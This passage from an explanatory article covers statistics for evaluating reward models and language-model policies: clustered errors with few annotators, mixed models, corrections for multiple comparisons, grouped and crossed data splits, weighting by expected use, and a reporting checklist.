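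Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few groups. According to *GYROval*, a standard rule is to have about 50 groups, and with 11 to 20, a test meant to give false positives 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time. Eight reserved annotators are far too few by that rule. A simple, cautious alternative is to calculate one accuracy per annotator and treat the eight accuracies as the data. With a standard deviation of 10 points between annotators and 250 comparisons each, the 95% interval extends about 9 points either side of the mean. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also finds that standard clustered intervals do badly on small evaluations, and gets better results from a Bayesian model that estimates the differences between groups along with the overall score.

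Mixed models can handle annotators and prompts together by estimating how much of the variation comes from each. The guidance behind NIST's summary, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), favours them, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) gives a short program for the crossed case. Mixed models need some care, however. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six language models on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects. The error on a difference between two models was 1.57 points when the analysis included only the subjects, and 1.30 when it also included the individual questions. In a simulation with weak grouping, the software sometimes estimated the groups' effect as exactly zero even though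 there was one.

Mandujano Reyes also found that testing many pairs of models produces false winners. In simulations of four equally good models, which form six pairs, at least one difference looked significant 19% of the time. Of the five significant differences among the six real models, only three remained significant after correction for the number of tests. A developer who compares four splits, several reward models and several kinds of annotator has the same problem. *evalci* (2026) is a free Python library for this sort of analysis, and its re-analysis of a public leaderboard found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models weren't significant after correction.

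### Reward models can rotate the folds, but large policies usually can't

Training a reward model takes little enough compute that a developer can do it several times. With the five-by-five grid, a developer can train 25 versions, each with a different cell as the strict test, so that every comparison is tested once. Five versions may be enough if the developer holds out annotator fold 1 with prompt fold 1, then 2 with 2, and so on. Every annotator and every customer is then new in one of the tests, which together cover 2,000 of the 10,000 comparisons. Training several versions also gives a better idea of how much the score depends on who was held out.

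Retraining a large policy even five times is usually too expensive, so the developer has to choose one partition in advance and keep to it. The old comparisons are of limited use for the test because they cover answers that other models wrote. Reserved customers can supply the prompts, but people who supplied no training comparisons should judge the policy's own answers. An AI judge can judge most of the answers if it is unrelated to the models that made the training data and agrees with the new human judges on a representative sample.

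A developer can still estimate how much familiar annotators inflate a policy's win rate, without retraining anything, by having training annotators and new ones judge the same answers. OpenAI did essentially this for InstructGPT. A precise estimate takes a lot of judges. With 20 judges per group, 50 comparisons per judge, a win rate near 70% and ρ at 0.05, the difference between the two win rates has a standard error of up to 3.8 points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be chance.

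The developer could also train a small policy against each fold's reward model and check whether the reward model's inflation shows up in the policy's win rate with new judges. A large policy might not behave the same way, but a large effect in the small policies would be a reason to spend more on the final test.

Reserved judges also stop being independent once the team acts on their feedback. If they complain that the policy is long-winded and the team shortens its answers for the next release, they have influenced the model. They can move to the validation set or start producing training data, but the next release needs new judges, so a developer who intends to make four releases should plan for four sets.

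### When a grouped split gives too low a score

The strict test assumes that everything is new, and real use is often milder than that. Suppose the reward model in the example has these accuracies:

| | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar annotators** | 74% | 69% |
| **New annotators** | 72% | 66% |

The public are all new, and if 80% of their requests are on familiar topics, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 72 + 0.2 × 66 = 70.8%. A random split would give about 74%, 3 points too high, and the strict test gives 66%, nearly 5 points too low. An evaluation can avoid both errors by weighting the cells by how common they are in real use, much as ecologists now match the distances in their tests to those on the map. The 74% would be right for a claim about only the 40 contractors and the same topics.

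Joeres and colleagues say the same about their own software, whose splits give "overly pessimistic results" if the model will be used on data much like its training data. The weights are the main weakness of this approach, because the developer of a new product has no record of what people will ask it. The developer can report the result for a range of weights, or estimate the weights from the prompts in a small public trial.

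Grouped splits can also give scores that are too low because they leave less data for training. Chopra, Moroni and colleagues (2021), in *Whole blood gene expression within days after total-body irradiation*, predicted from blood samples which of 24 irradiated minipigs would survive. Their random split always gave accuracy equal to or higher than their grouped split. They call the grouped estimate "downwardly biased" because of underfitting, but the bias is probably small, since they held out only two animals at a time and trained on the other 22. It is likely to be larger for a crossed split that trains on 64% of the data. Training on random subsets of different sizes shows how quickly accuracy improves with more data, and so roughly how much to add to the measured accuracy to estimate the final model's.

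Sometimes it is better to collect new evaluation data than to split the old data. As Wadoux and colleagues argued in the case of maps, a random sample from the target population gives an unbiased estimate without any need to choose folds or weights. If the developer asks randomly selected new users to each send one prompt and choose between two answers, familiar and unfamiliar topics come up in the right proportions. Each person judges once, so the design effect is 1, and 743 people give as precise an estimate as the 10,000 comparisons from 40 contractors. All the old data can then be used for training.

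A random sample is hard to get. People who agree to take part may be more enthusiastic than those who don't, and there is no list of future users to draw from. One judgement per person also can't show whether someone is consistent. Still, for a model already in public use, asking a few hundred randomly chosen users will often be cheaper and more convincing than using an elaborate split. For a model still in development, a crossed split of the existing data can at least show which links to worry about before anyone recruits new judges.

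### A reporting checklist

- **Claim.** Name the people, prompts and topics to which the score should apply.
- **Groups.** Give the number of annotators, customers, templates and topics, and the share of the data from the largest of each. Say which ones nobody recorded.
- **Remaining links.** List what training and test still have in common, including the annotation vendor, the instructions and any related AI judge.
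- **Use of the test data.** Say when the team reserved it, and describe every decision for which anyone looked at the results.
- **Scores.** Report the random split, each grouped split and the combined one, with equal amounts of training data, and say how much data the combined split discarded.
- **Expected use.** Give the weights for familiar and new groups, and the evidence for them.
- **Uncertainty.** Report the ordinary and clustered standard errors, the number of groups in the test and the estimate of ρ.
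- **Judges of the policy.** Say how many there were, how the developer recruited them, and whether any of them had supplied training comparisons.
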